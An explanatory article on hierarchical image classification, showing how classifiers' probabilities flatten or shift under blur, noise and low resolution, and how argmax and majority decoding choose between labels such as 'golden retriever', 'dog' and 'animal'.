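# How image classifiers' labels change as images degrade, and how decoding rules affect the result

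## How can the same probabilities give a specific label or a general one?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes. The network computes a score for every class. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. A separate rule, called the decoding rule or decoder, then turns the probabilities into a label. The usual decoder picks the class with the highest probability.

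The choice of decoder matters more when some classes are kinds of other classes, as a golden retriever is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. A class hierarchy arranges such classes in a tree, where each class is a kind of the class above it. Every class in the tree is a node. The most specific classes, at the ends of the branches, are the leaves, and the class at the top, which contains all the others, is the root. A leaf's ancestors are the nodes between it and the root, including the root. A blurry photograph of a golden retriever may still plainly show a dog but no longer show the breed, and "dog" is then a more sensible answer than a guess at the breed.

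Most modern classification models give probabilities only to leaves, the most specific labels in the tree (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, 2024), so they have no output for a general label such as "dog". The decoder gets a probability for "dog" by adding up the probabilities of the leaves beneath it.

### Adding up a small tree

Take a tree with eight leaves, each three steps below the root, and suppose that a classifier gives one photograph these probabilities:

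```
root (everything)             1.00
├─ animal                     0.86
│  ├─ dog                     0.70
│  │  ├─ golden retriever     0.40
│  │  └─ Labrador             0.30
│  └─ cat                     0.16
│     ├─ tabby                0.10
│     └─ Persian              0.06
└─ instrument                 0.14
   ├─ string                  0.09
   │  ├─ guitar               0.05
   │  └─ cello                0.04
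   └─ wind                    0.05
      ├─ flute                0.03
      └─ horn                 0.02
```

The classifier outputs probabilities only for the eight leaves. The probability of any other node n, written p(n), is the sum of the probabilities of all the leaves under it. So p(dog) = 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and p(animal) = 0.70 + 0.16 = 0.86. We can add the probabilities because an image can have only one true leaf. A node is therefore never less probable than anything beneath it, and the root always has probability 1. This assumes that every image belongs to some leaf, but a photograph of a bicycle, which fits none of the leaves, would also get eight probabilities that sum to one.

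In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Deng, Krause and colleagues summed leaf probabilities from support-vector machines, an earlier type of classifier. *GHiML* (2026) describes the same summation using softmax probabilities for 10,000 species.

A classifier can score "dog" by summing the probabilities that a plain softmax gives to each breed. *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* (Valmadre, 2022) compared this method on large image collections with top-down classifiers, which first learn to tell dogs from cats and then learn the breeds within each. The summed softmax did better on fine labels and also on coarse ones, where one might expect top-down classifiers to have the advantage. Valmadre suggests that because coarse classes are visually very mixed, a network learns them better as a union of distinct narrow classes. Consistent with this, training on fine classes gave better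 accuracy on coarse ones than training on the coarse classes directly. The advantage of the summed softmax shrinks for classes that the network did not see in training.

The probability of a general label is the sum of the probabilities of the specific labels under it, so it can be high even when each of those is low. Goren and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a brain scan for which a model assigns 0.33 to each of three subtypes of malignant tumour. A system that can only name a subtype or abstain would probably abstain, because no subtype stands out. A system that can also use general labels could answer "malignant" with probability 0.99, which is what a doctor most urgently needs to know.

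### Correct and specific

A prediction is correct if it is the true leaf or one of the true leaf's ancestors. If the photograph above shows a Labrador, then "Labrador", "dog", "animal" and the root are all correct, but "golden retriever" is wrong even though it is the most probable leaf.

They are obviously not equally useful. Specificity is how much a label narrows down the possible leaves, and there are two common ways to measure it. One is depth, the number of steps from the root. The other is information:

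I(n) = log(number of leaves in the tree / number of leaves under n)

With logarithms to base 2, information is measured in bits. The uncertainty among eight equally likely leaves is 3 bits. The answer "dog" reduces the possible leaves to two and the uncertainty to 1 bit, so it provides 2 bits of information. The formula depends only on the number of leaves, not on the classifier's probabilities, so a node's information is the same for every photograph.

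| Label | p(n) | Leaves still possible | I(n) | Correct for a Labrador? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever | 0.40 | 1 | 3 bits | no |
| dog | 0.70 | 2 | 2 bits | yes |
| animal | 0.86 | 4 | 1 bit | yes |
| root | 1.00 | 8 | 0 bits | yes |

Information in bits equals depth in this tidy tree but not in a lopsided one, which is why Valmadre prefers information. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, include about 120 dog breeds and about 60 bird species. By the formula, "dog" gives roughly 3 bits and "bird" roughly 4, out of about 10 for a leaf. The label "dog" therefore leaves out about 7 of the 10 bits that a breed name would give.

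If the probabilities are trustworthy (a big assumption), p(n) is also the chance that the label n is correct. Labels further down the table are more likely to be correct but give less information, and the label at the bottom can never be wrong. Deng and colleagues pointed out that a system can always be right by calling every object an "entity", though nobody would want that system. Valmadre notes that the usual rule, "pick the most probable class", would also always return the root if it were applied to all nodes instead of only the leaves.

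A correctness score means little on its own. A system that is right on 95% of photographs might be excellent, or it might answer "animal" to nearly everything. A specificity score on its own is also inadequate, because a decoder that always chooses a leaf label, the most specific kind, gets a perfect score however often that label is wrong. Valmadre recommends reporting measures of correctness and specificity together.

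### Three decoders

Three decoding rules cover most of the ground between a bold guess and an empty answer:

- Argmax decoding predicts the leaf with the highest probability, which for the photograph above is "golden retriever".
- Majority decoding predicts the deepest node whose probability exceeds one half, which is "dog".
- Expected-score decoding predicts the answer whose average score, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, is highest, so its choice depends on how the score rewards detail and punishes error.

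All three decoding rules use the same eight probabilities, so the label can change from "golden retriever" to "dog" without any change to the network. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) also treats decoding as a separate step, applied to a classifier that has already been trained.

In majority decoding, "majority" means more than half of the probability that one model assigns in a single run on one image. The rule always returns a label, because the root always passes the threshold. In much of machine learning, "majority" instead refers to votes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), for example, describes a system in which several classifiers each output one class, and a class wins if more than half of them choose it. If no class gets that many votes, the system gives no output. *StableTTA* (2026) covers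 voting among several models and also among altered copies of a single image, which requires running one model once per copy.

### The trees behind the experiments

Real hierarchies are larger and messier than the eight-leaf example. ImageNet takes its structure from WordNet, a database of English words that links nouns by "is a kind of" relations. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection has 14,197,122 images under 21,841 WordNet concepts. Most researchers use a version with 1,000 classes. The organisers chose these classes so that none is an ancestor of another, which makes them suitable as leaves. Deng and colleagues count 676 internal nodes above them.

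WordNet is not quite a tree, because a concept can have more than one parent. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) therefore pruned it to make a tree for a 608-class subset of ImageNet. They kept each class's longest path to the root and removed internal nodes with only one child. They also had to move a few classes by hand, including traffic lights, which WordNet lists under an abstract concept. The resulting tree, tieredImageNet-H, has 843 nodes.

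The other common source is iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of living things and agree on what they show. Its hierarchy is biological taxonomy, and *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* (2023) lists the ranks as kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. The 2019 edition has 1,010 species, all at the same depth, in a tree of 1,190 nodes. A later edition, which *GHiML* uses, has 10,000 species and more than 16,000 nodes.

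iNaturalist is a natural place to want coarser labels. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, illustrate its difficulty with two ladybirds, one with two spots and one with seven. An image too blurry for anyone to count the spots could still show a ladybird.

Falling back to a parent helps only if the classes that a network confuses tend to share one. If golden retriever and cello were siblings in the small tree, their parent would have a probability of just 0.44, and Labrador's 0.30 would count towards a different parent. Neither WordNet nor taxonomy is based on how things look, so the classes that networks confuse might not have shared parents. To test how much the arrangement matters, Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the nodes of both hierarchies and repeated their experiments. The networks' mistakes were much further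 from the true class in the shuffled trees, so the original hierarchies do seem to follow visual similarity well enough to be useful.

### Making the same image worse

Researchers use graded degradation to see how decoders respond to poor images. They damage one image in increasingly severe steps by adding blur or noise or lowering its resolution. The object and its true label stay the same, so any change in the predicted label comes from the damage. Plaud and colleagues, for instance, show one photograph of a golden retriever at four blur levels, from none to heavy.

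Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of this kind, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains ImageNet's validation images with 15 types of damage, each applied at five severity levels. Some types imitate an out-of-focus or moving camera, others imitate electronic noise, snow or fog, and one enlarges a low-resolution copy until the pixels show. The levels are comparable only within a type. Fog at level 3 may hide far more than a change of brightness at level 3, so Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a network's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, on the same damage.

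It may be unfair to expect a label as specific as "golden retriever" when an image is badly degraded. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for a different purpose, leaves out the fifth severity level because the damage often obscures the object. In *LEVIRDet* (2026), a collection of aerial and satellite images, annotators label each aircraft, ship or vehicle as specifically as the image allows, and use a broader category when the detail is gone.

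Relabeling blurred images with more general labels is a reasonable way to build a dataset, but it would spoil a comparison of decoders. Suppose an annotator relabels a blurred golden retriever as "dog", and argmax decoding answers "Labrador". Valmadre's scoring convention does not count a prediction below the true node as an error, so the wrong breed would not be penalized. If the leaf label stays "golden retriever", "Labrador" is an error and "dog" is correct at every level of blur.

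## What happens to a classifier's probabilities as an image is blurred or corrupted?

Blur usually lowers the probability of the most likely class and raises the probabilities of others, but the top label can stay the same for a while as the blur increases. If a network gives the right class 0.9 on a clean photograph and 0.6 on a damaged copy, its accuracy has not changed, but the decoder receives quite different probabilities. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in systems that accept a label only above a confidence threshold, where damage can cause the system to reject a correct label it would otherwise have accepted.

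Where the lost probability goes also matters for a decoder that can fall back to a general label. If it moves from golden retriever to Labrador, "dog" stays as probable as before, but if it moves to cello, "dog" becomes less probable too.

### Entropy

The usual measure of how spread out the probabilities are is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over all the leaves. Entropy is zero when one leaf has all the probability. It is highest when all leaves are equally probable, where it equals the logarithm of the number of leaves. The eight-leaf example from the previous section has an entropy of 2.29 bits out of a possible 3. Entropy differs from photograph to photograph, unlike the information of a node.

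Entropy does not depend on how the labels are arranged in the tree. Swapping the probabilities of Labrador (0.30) and cello (0.04) in that example leaves the entropy at 2.29 bits but lowers p(dog) from 0.70 to 0.44. A rise in entropy therefore shows that a classifier has become less sure, but not whether a coarser label would help.

### A blur study from 2016

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, made one of the first systematic measurements of how blur affects image recognition. They tested VGG-16, a network trained on mostly sharp photographs, on blurred copies of ImageNet's validation images. They first resized every image to 384 pixels on its shorter side so that a given blur would be equally strong across images.

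They imitated several causes of blur. A disk-shaped blur stands for a lens out of focus, a straight line for a moving subject, and a random curved path for a shaking camera. They also used Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which nearby pixels count most. Their accuracy figures are top-5, which means that a prediction counts as right if the true class is among the five most probable. These are the results with images resized again to 256 pixels for the network:

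| Blur | Top-5 accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1.18 |
| out of focus, radius 2 | 88.1% | |
| out of focus, radius 4 | 81.5% | 2.61 |
| out of focus, radius 6 | 72.7% | |
| out of focus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 3.80 |
| horizontal motion, length 4 | 89.1% | |
| horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.3% | |
| camera shake | 69.0% | |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 4 | 62.4% | |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 8 | 17.4% | |

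Entropy more than tripled between the sharp images and the heaviest out-of-focus blur. If the entropies use natural logarithms, as is normal in deep learning, they correspond to probability spread evenly over about 3, 14 and 45 classes. VGG-16 made many more mistakes on blurred images, but it was also much less confident.

In one example, VGG-16 ranked the true class of a sharp photograph first, with a high probability. After a radius-8 blur, the true class fell to sixth place, and even the top-ranked class had a fairly low probability.

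Resizing a blurred image before classification can also greatly change the probabilities the decoder receives, because enlarging the image enlarges the blur. When Vasiljevic and colleagues resized the radius-8 images to 512 pixels instead of 256, top-5 accuracy fell from 61.0% to 22.5%. On sharp images, the two sizes gave almost the same accuracy.

Blur raised the entropy mainly because VGG-16 had not learned to use blurred images, which still contained most of the information it needed. The researchers trained the network for three more passes through the data on a mixture of sharp and out-of-focus images. At blur radius 8, top-5 accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.0% and entropy fell from 3.80 to 1.66, while accuracy on sharp images dropped by 0.3 percentage points.

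High entropy on a blurred image depends on both the image and the network's training. For the same blurred photo of a golden retriever, one network's training may justify a specific prediction while another's does not.

### Reversion to a constant prediction

As blur and other damage get worse, a classifier's probabilities may approach fixed values. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's outputs tend towards a single constant prediction as inputs move further from the training data. That constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without the input.

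For a classifier, the best blind prediction is simply the class frequencies in the training data. Suppose a fraction qᵢ of the training images belongs to class i, and a classifier must give the same probabilities pᵢ to every image. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, charges −log of the probability given to the true class, so the average loss is

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ), which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. H(q) does not depend on the prediction p, so the loss is smallest when p = q. If 30% of the training images show dogs, the best prediction without seeing the image gives "dog" a probability of 0.30.

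Kang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring two distances. To measure how far the test images were from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. It scores 0.5 when the sets look the same and 1 when it can separate them perfectly. To measure how far the network's output was from the constant prediction, they computed KL(p‖q) between the output and the training frequencies, and averaged it over the test images.

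The experiments used eight datasets, including small photographs with artificial damage (CIFAR10-C), sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, product photographs compared with clip art, blurred faces, skin lesions from patients in different countries, and Amazon reviews. For networks that predicted a number or a reward instead of a class, the researchers used the matching constant and distance. Across the datasets, outputs clearly tended to be closer to the constant when the test data was easier to tell from the training data.

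The 2016 entropies can be converted into distances from the constant. When all K classes are equally common in training, KL(p‖q) = log K − H(p), so the distance falls by as much as the entropy rises. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly similar size, so the maximum entropy is about 6.9 in natural-log units. By this arithmetic, VGG-16 started 5.7 away from the constant on sharp images and was still 3.1 away at radius 8. The network had moved a bit less than half of the way to the constant, even though the blur was heavy enough to push the true class out of the top five in 39% of images.

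### Why the outputs flatten

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the weights of a trained network respond mainly to the small set of directions that training images use. Features from unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights produces smaller values. This effect accumulates, and the features in later layers are much smaller than normal. Most of the output then comes from the biases, which are the same for every image.

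The shrinking features explain why the output becomes constant, but not why it settles near the training frequencies. So the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero and found that the biases alone produced an output close to the best prediction possible without seeing the image. They saw features shrink in networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, and in a larger network for ImageNet.

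They also proved a version of the result for simplified networks with two classes. Training in that setting favours weight matrices that respond to almost a single direction, so features outside that direction collapse. The final bias depends on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It matches the best blind prediction if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The proof assumes this condition.

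Suppose that all leaves in the eight-leaf tree have equal biases, and that damage halves the size of the last layer's features without changing their direction. This halves the differences between the leaves' scores before the softmax, so each leaf's new probability is the square root of its old one, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

| | Full-size features | Half-size features | Zero features |
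|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| Labrador | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| dog | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| animal | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| entropy | 2.29 bits | 2.80 bits | 3 bits |

Golden retriever stays the most probable leaf until the features vanish. But "dog" loses probability along with the breeds, because the flattening also shifts probability to cats and instruments. Blur would hide the breed and leave "dog" intact only if the features that separate breeds shrank faster than the features that separate dogs from cellos. That is plausible for blur, since breeds differ in finer details, but reversion to a constant does not by itself imply it.

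### When reversion fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. One is adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. On handwritten digits altered this way, the outputs moved away from the constant and the features grew instead of shrinking. This may be because the alteration aligns the features with the network's weights.

The other exception is more relevant to ordinary image damage. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as predicted when the researchers blurred the faces. When they added impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels), its features grew, its outputs moved away from the constant, and its age estimates went up. The researchers guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. This network predicts a number rather than a class, but a classifier could presumably make a similar mistake with any texture that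 noise resembles.

The researchers say plainly that they do not know which properties of unfamiliar images decide when reversion happens, or how far it goes.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, expect a network's outputs to converge to a constant as inputs move away from the training data if the network has many-dimensional inputs, a softmax output, and normalisation layers, which keep the features within bounds. They expect outputs to diverge in networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs without normalisation. Beyond the training data, the predictions of such a network continue in a straight line, so its error grows without limit. Image classifiers are in the first group.

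A softmax output can't grow without limit, but this doesn't guarantee that the probabilities will be spread evenly across the classes. The classifier can still put nearly all its probability on one wrong class. Rocha and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Hein and co-workers that networks built from the common ReLU unit can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data.

### A few favoured wrong classes

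There is good evidence that some damage pushes predictions towards particular wrong classes. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed people and three networks the same images in 16 categories, such as dog, car and bottle. Moderate noise lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 90% to 44%, but people's only from 81% to 75%. With strong noise, the other two networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, labelled nearly every image "bottle".

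The category chosen most often usually differed between networks and types of damage, and it did not simply follow the training frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues therefore concluded that the networks were not falling back on those frequencies, although doing so would have been sensible with no signal left. A longer follow-up, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), found the same bias in three networks, growing as the signal weakened, while people still spread their answers about evenly over the categories.

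This result and that of Kang and colleagues can both be right, because the two groups measured different things. Geirhos and colleagues counted top labels across many images, while Kang and colleagues compared the full set of probabilities for each image with a constant. Suppose a network gives "bottle" a probability of 0.07 and each of the other 15 categories 0.062 on every image. Its top label is always "bottle", even though its probabilities are nearly equal. A tiny difference in the biases would be enough to produce the 2017 result.

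A tiny tilt in the probabilities cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". The paper averaged CLIP's probabilities over many damaged images and compared the averages with the true shares of the classes. All four groups of damage tested (noise, blur, weather and digital) moved the averages further from the true shares. A tiny tilt would hardly have shown up in these averages, because they were computed from probabilities rather than top labels. The paper's explanation is that the damage leaves a trace in CLIP's features that happens to match some descriptions better than others.

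In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) tested an ImageNet network on images covered in heavy artificial fog. The network labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", although the true share was 0.2%, probably because fog resembles the steam around a geyser. In their account, damage moves the features of different classes closer together while the boundaries between classes stay where they were, so whole groups of images end up on the wrong side. Medium Gaussian noise barely changed the shares of the predicted classes, but the noise was at level 3 and the fog at level 5, so the two results are not directly comparable.

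Nielen and colleagues also show that trying to fix a network by adjusting it during use to lower the entropy of its outputs can make things worse. On the foggy images, this adjustment raised the share of "geyser" from 25.5% to 99.3%.

In the label hierarchy, "golden retriever" and "geyser" share only very general ancestors. If fog moves probability from "golden retriever" to "geyser", "dog" and "animal" lose that probability too, so choosing a more general label recovers little of it.

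### Blur, noise, compression and low resolution

ImageNet-C is the natural place to compare types of damage. Its 15 types fall into the same four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** out of focus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich report a network's errors on each type of damage as a percentage of AlexNet's. This is useful for comparing networks but misleading for comparing types of damage. ResNet-50, for example, gets 75 for out-of-focus blur, 77 for pixelation and 77 for JPEG compression. These scores mean that it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on each type, not that the three types are equally hard.

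*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that AlexNet correctly classified 35.7% of JPEG-compressed images, 26.5% of pixelated ones, 10.9% of those with Gaussian blur, 9.2% of those out of focus and 8.4% of those with reduced contrast. This ranking depends on how strongly each corruption was applied, so it doesn't show that blur is always worse than compression.

Types of damage also differ in whether they remove or add fine detail. Blur and low resolution remove it, while noise adds it, which may be why impulse noise enlarged the features of the age-estimating network and blur shrank them. JPEG compression discards some detail and adds visible artefacts. Every image in ImageNet-C is also lightly compressed, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the files as JPEGs.

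A classifier that tolerates one type of corruption may not tolerate another, even when both are types of blur. When Vasiljevic and colleagues trained VGG-16 on out-of-focus images, its accuracy on images blurred by camera shake rose from 69.0% to 80.8%, but its accuracy on images blurred by horizontal motion fell from 83.3% to 80.7%. Training on camera shake helped with every type of blur they tested.

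Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier's confidence, but *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) offers some evidence of how confidence changes on damaged images. The method it studies keeps every class whose score passes a threshold, with the thresholds set on clean images. On damaged images, sometimes no class passes. Although changes in brightness and contrast are both roughly changes in lighting, this happened for 6.3% of images with a medium change in brightness and 75.7% of images with the most severe change in contrast.

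*SwordBench* found that CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly from severity level 3 with Gaussian noise, but only from level 4 with shot noise. A test that stopped at level 2 could easily miss both drops.

Lowering the resolution also has little effect on accuracy at first, then reduces it steeply. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 versions of ten models that match images to text, using images reduced to between 128 and 16 pixels on a side and then enlarged. Accuracy began to fall only below 64 pixels. Many of the wrong labels were still reasonable, such as a vulture for a bald eagle.

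That is encouraging for coarser labels, since vultures and eagles are both birds of prey. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and Pathak and colleagues also count confusing a church with a volcano as reasonable. A person can see the resemblance in a 16-pixel image, but a class hierarchy based on what things are would place the two far apart.

### How recent models hold up

The accuracy figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 are history. Newer image models cope far better with damage, though not equally well. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of them by training a simple classifier on top of each model's fixed features:

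| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

All five classifiers score within two percentage points of each other on clean images, but their scores on damaged images differ by more than half. Clean-image scores are therefore almost no help in choosing a classifier for poor photographs.

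Part of the improvement seems to come from features that change less as the image degrades. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's features for 100 ImageNet photographs before and after blurring them or reducing their resolution. The features stayed similar even when the photographs looked badly degraded. A classifier that receives nearly the same features will give nearly the same probabilities, so it may still identify the breed at a level of blur where VGG-16's probabilities had already flattened out.

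Other widely used models remain fragile. Deng, Bao and colleagues report that a mid-sized version of CLIP averages only 24.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and that the best combination of repairs they tried raised this to 32.4%. In the low-resolution tests, larger models generally lost less accuracy, and the quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models built for higher-resolution input did worse on tiny images, probably because they have to enlarge the images more.

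Even within one model, some photographs lose much more probability than others under the same damage. Wei and colleagues used this to predict failures in 44 classifiers. They artificially damaged clean photographs, measured how much of the true class's probability remained on average, and then examined camera pictures of the same photographs shown on a screen. The 20% of photographs with the lowest averages accounted for 67% of the failures under mild conditions. The 20% with the lowest confidence on the clean originals accounted for 58%.

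## How do argmax and majority decoding choose a label?

Argmax decoding is the best rule if only an exact answer counts. If a classifier gives a leaf probability p, that leaf has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so the most probable leaf is the least likely to be wrong. In the eight-leaf example, "golden retriever" has a 60% chance of being wrong, and "Labrador", the next most probable leaf, has a 70% chance. These figures and all the derivations that follow assume that the classifier's probabilities are correct.

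Argmax decoding compares only leaves, so it can never produce a general label such as "dog". This does not lower its score when only exact answers count, because the true label is always a leaf, and "dog" is never an exact match even for a photograph of a dog. Plaud and colleagues admit that this result looks trivial, but they state it because researchers often use argmax decoding and then judge the labels by other measures, for which argmax is not the best rule.

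### From tree distance to majority decoding

Tree distance is the number of steps on the shortest path through the tree from the predicted node to the true leaf, so a near miss counts as a smaller error than a distant one. If the photograph shows a Labrador, "dog" is one step away. "Golden retriever" is two steps away (up to "dog", then down to "Labrador"), and so is "animal". "Guitar" is six steps away because the path runs through the root. The wrong breed and "animal" therefore have the same tree distance, though not everyone would agree that they are equally bad errors.

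Since the true leaf is unknown, the quantity to minimise is the expected distance, which is the average distance to all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities. Start at any node and move one step down to a child n. If the true leaf is under n, which has probability p(n), the prediction is now one step closer. If the true leaf is anywhere else, the prediction is one step further away, because the path now has to go back up through the parent first. The expected distance therefore changes by

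(1 − p(n)) − p(n) = 1 − 2p(n)

This is negative only when p(n) is more than one half. In the eight-leaf example, the first two steps down pay off and the third does not:

| Label | p(n) | Change from parent | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | 1.00 | | 3.00 |
| animal | 0.86 | −0.72 | 2.28 |
| dog | 0.70 | −0.40 | 1.88 |
| golden retriever | 0.40 | +0.20 | 2.08 |

The same calculation finds the best node in the whole tree. Two siblings can't both have more than half of the probability, and a node's ancestors are always at least as probable as the node itself, so the nodes above one half form a single path down from the root. Any node's expected distance is the root's expected distance plus the sum of 1 − 2p over the nodes on the way down, where p is each node's probability. Each term is negative when p is above one half and positive when p is below it, so the expected distance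 is smallest at the deepest node with p above one half.

Majority decoding starts at the root and keeps moving to whichever child has more than half of the total probability, stopping when no child does. Moving to a child with exactly half leaves the expected distance unchanged, so stopping at the parent is just as good. Plaud and colleagues say that such ties do not occur with the probabilities real networks produce.

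Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification*, proved that this rule minimises expected tree distance. They found it surprising that the rule does not depend on step lengths. If the step from "animal" to "dog" counted as five steps instead of one, taking it would change the expected distance by 5 × (1 − 2p(dog)), which has the same sign as 1 − 2p(dog). *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss* (2018) splits the argument into two comparisons. A node with probability below one half has a larger expected distance than its parent, and a node with a descendant above one half has a larger expected distance than that descendant.

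Ramaswamy and colleagues also connect majority decoding to a simpler problem, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 1/2 for declining. Answering is then worthwhile only if the answer is at least 50% likely to be right. Majority decoding amounts to solving this problem separately at each level of the tree and keeping the deepest answer. In their worked example, the most probable class has probability 0.7 at the first level below the root, 0.6 at the second and 0.2 at the third, so the label comes from the second level.

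### A stricter threshold

Cao, Feng and An (2024), in *Consistent Hierarchical Classification with A Generalized Metric*, reach the same threshold by counting nodes instead of steps. The path between the prediction and the true leaf includes the step just above a node exactly when one of the two, but not both, is at or below that node, so tree distance is the number of such nodes.

This turns the choice of a label into a yes-or-no question for each node, whether the true leaf is under it. Each wrong answer adds one to the distance, so the best answer is yes if p(n) is above one half and no if it is below. The answers can't conflict when the probabilities are summed from one softmax, because the nodes above one half lie on a single path. With a separate classifier for each node, the answer could be yes for both "dog" and "cello".

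The main complaint of Cao and colleagues is that one half is a weak guarantee. It means only that the label is more likely to be right than wrong. They propose a generalised tree distance that adds a charge c, between 0 and 1, for each step of depth in the prediction:

generalised distance = tree distance + c × depth of the prediction

Moving down to n now changes the expected loss by 1 − 2p(n) + c, so the move lowers the loss only when p(n) is above (1 + c)/2. With c = 0, this threshold is 0.5 and the label in the eight-leaf example is "dog". With c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 and the label is "animal". With c = 0.8, the threshold is 0.9 and only the root's probability exceeds it.

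The penalty c applies even to correct predictions, so it is best understood as controlling how cautious the rule is rather than as the penalty for any particular mistake. Choosing the threshold to keep errors below a target rate is a separate problem.

### Why the majority label climbs

A simple model of image damage mixes a classifier's original probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every leaf the same probability. Let s be the proportion of the uniform distribution in the mixture, from 0 for the original image to 1 when no information is left. If a fraction u(n) of all leaves are under node n, the new probability of n is

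(1 − s) × p(n) + s × u(n)

Setting this equal to one half and solving for s gives the point at which n loses its majority:

s = (p(n) − 1/2) / (p(n) − u(n))

The model is an idealised form of the reversion to a constant prediction seen in some networks. The value of s is not a blur level, and real image damage spreads probability less evenly than the model does.

In one example, the eight-leaf classifier gives a clear photograph probabilities of 0.80 for golden retriever, 0.92 for dog and 0.96 for animal. These nodes cover one eighth, one quarter and one half of the leaves, respectively.

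- Golden retriever loses its majority at s = 0.30 / 0.675 = 0.44.
- Dog loses its majority at s = 0.42 / 0.67 = 0.63.
- Animal loses its majority at s = 0.46 / 0.46 = 1, when nothing of the original probabilities is left.

| s | golden retriever | dog | animal | Majority label | Argmax label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 | golden retriever | golden retriever |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.78 | golden retriever | golden retriever |
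| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.68 | dog | golden retriever |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.59 | animal | golden retriever |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | root | all leaves tie |

The majority label moves up the hierarchy because a parent always has at least as much probability as its child, so the parent can't lose its majority before the child does. General nodes also lose less probability as the distribution approaches uniform, where "animal" still has one half but "golden retriever" has only one eighth. If the damage increases in large jumps, the label can skip a level. For instance, going from s = 0.4 to s = 0.8 changes the label from "golden retriever" to "animal".

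This example relies on a balanced tree. Suppose instead that 60% of the leaves are animals and 40% are instruments, and that the photograph shows a guitar, with p(animal) starting at 0.02. The formula gives s = 0.83, which is now the point where "animal" gains a majority. With any more mixing, majority decoding labels the guitar an animal, purely because most of the tree's leaves are animals. Under uniform mixing, a majority label that starts out correct can become wrong only if a wrong branch holds more than half of the leaves.

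### Why flattening alone does not cause argmax errors

Uniform mixing doesn't change the argmax label for any s below 1. It multiplies every leaf's probability by 1 − s and then adds the same amount to each, so the leaves stay in the same order. In the example above, Labrador starts at 0.12. At s = 0.99, golden retriever has a probability of 0.132 and Labrador has 0.125, so argmax decoding still gives the right breed.

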